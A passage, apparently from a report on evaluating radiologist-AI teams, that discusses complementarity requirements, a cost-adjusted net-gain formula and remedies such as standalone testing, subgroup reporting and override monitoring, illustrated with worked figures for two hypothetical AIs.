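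Ferrario and colleagues give no fixed rule for weighing these kinds of evidence because they think the importance of each depends on the setting. An auditor using their list of things to check still has to decide how much strength in one can offset weakness in another.

Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because developers would pursue it and neglect the rest of the process. In the example of A and B, the team with A would fail the requirement because it gets 886 answers right and A alone gets 900. A developer could meet the requirement by supplying a less accurate AI that the same radiologist could improve on.

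They also propose subtracting the cost of teamwork from its benefit:

net gain = (error rate of the better member − error rate of the team) − λ × cost.

The organisation chooses λ, the smallest improvement it will accept for each unit of cost. A hospital might require at least five fewer errors for every extra hour of work. The team with B makes 82 errors, compared with 150 for B alone. If settling each of the 310 disagreements takes a minute, the team avoids about 13 errors per extra hour and easily passes. Compared with A alone, which makes 100 errors, the team avoids only about 3.5 per extra hour and fails, even before counting the time the radiologist spends on the first reading. The formula compares a team only with its own members, so a buyer should also compare the team with the best AI available.

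### Remedies

Several remedies could reduce these costs, but few have had a realistic test.

| Remedy | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Publish both the AI's score and the team's | In use for some medical software |
| Test the AI with the person removed | In use as standalone testing |
| Publish the four-way table of right and wrong answers | Used in research |
| Keep the AI accurate and train only the hand-over rule | Tried on past medical cases |
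| Retest when the users change | Proposed; simulations have tested rules that adapt |
| Declare intended weak spots before testing | Proposed only |
| Set a minimum accuracy for each type of case | Proposed only |

A manufacturer that has already run a reader study could publish the four-way table at little extra cost. The table would show how many errors the AI shares with its users and how many it leaves for them to catch. Manufacturers should report it separately for each important group of patients and type of case. In their proposed checklist, Ferrario and colleagues also ask for results by subgroup, compared with those of the person alone and the AI alone.

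Testing the AI with the person removed shows how much damage an inattentive user could do. For B, right answers fall from 918 to 850. Real inattention is usually partial, so an auditor could also test people late in a long session or with too little time. The auditor should choose the benchmark in advance, because the verdict depends on it. With 918 right answers, B's team does better than either the person or B alone, but it falls well short of the oracle ceiling of 980, the stricter benchmark that Ferrario uses.

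A minimum accuracy for each type of case would limit the damage when nobody checks the AI's answers. Suppose a developer requires B to be right on 90% of the cases the radiologist reads correctly, instead of 84%, and this causes B to lose 20 right answers on the remaining cases. B alone then gets 880 right instead of 850, while the team with a careful radiologist gets 912 instead of 918. The safer version does better if the radiologist accepts answers without thinking on more than about a sixth of cases. The developer cannot know in advance which scans the radiologist will read correctly, so in practice it would have to set the minimums for types of case it can recognise, such as large tumours.

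Retesting after every change of staff would be expensive, but a clinic can monitor some warning signs cheaply. Campagner and colleagues suggest tracking how often people disagree with the AI and how often they correct it. A radiologist who settles 80% of each kind of disagreement correctly would overrule B on 140 of 1,000 cases, rightly on 104 and wrongly on 36. The clinic can count these overrides without knowing the true diagnoses. If they fell to 50 per 1,000 cases, it would have good reason to retest, although it couldn't tell from the count alone whether the radiologist had become careless or the cases had changed.

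Keeping the AI accurate and training only the hand-over rule removes more of the drawbacks than any other remedy. The AI has no intended weak spots, its standalone score means what buyers expect, and it still gets 90% of cases right if the radiologist accepts everything. Dvijotham and colleagues' results on past mammograms, described earlier, show that such a rule can work. But no rule can help when the AI and the radiologist are both wrong. With A, even perfect hand-overs would give 910 right answers, fewer than the 918 an attentive radiologist reaches with B. An auditor would still have to check the rule for fairness, because it determines whose scans a radiologist reads.
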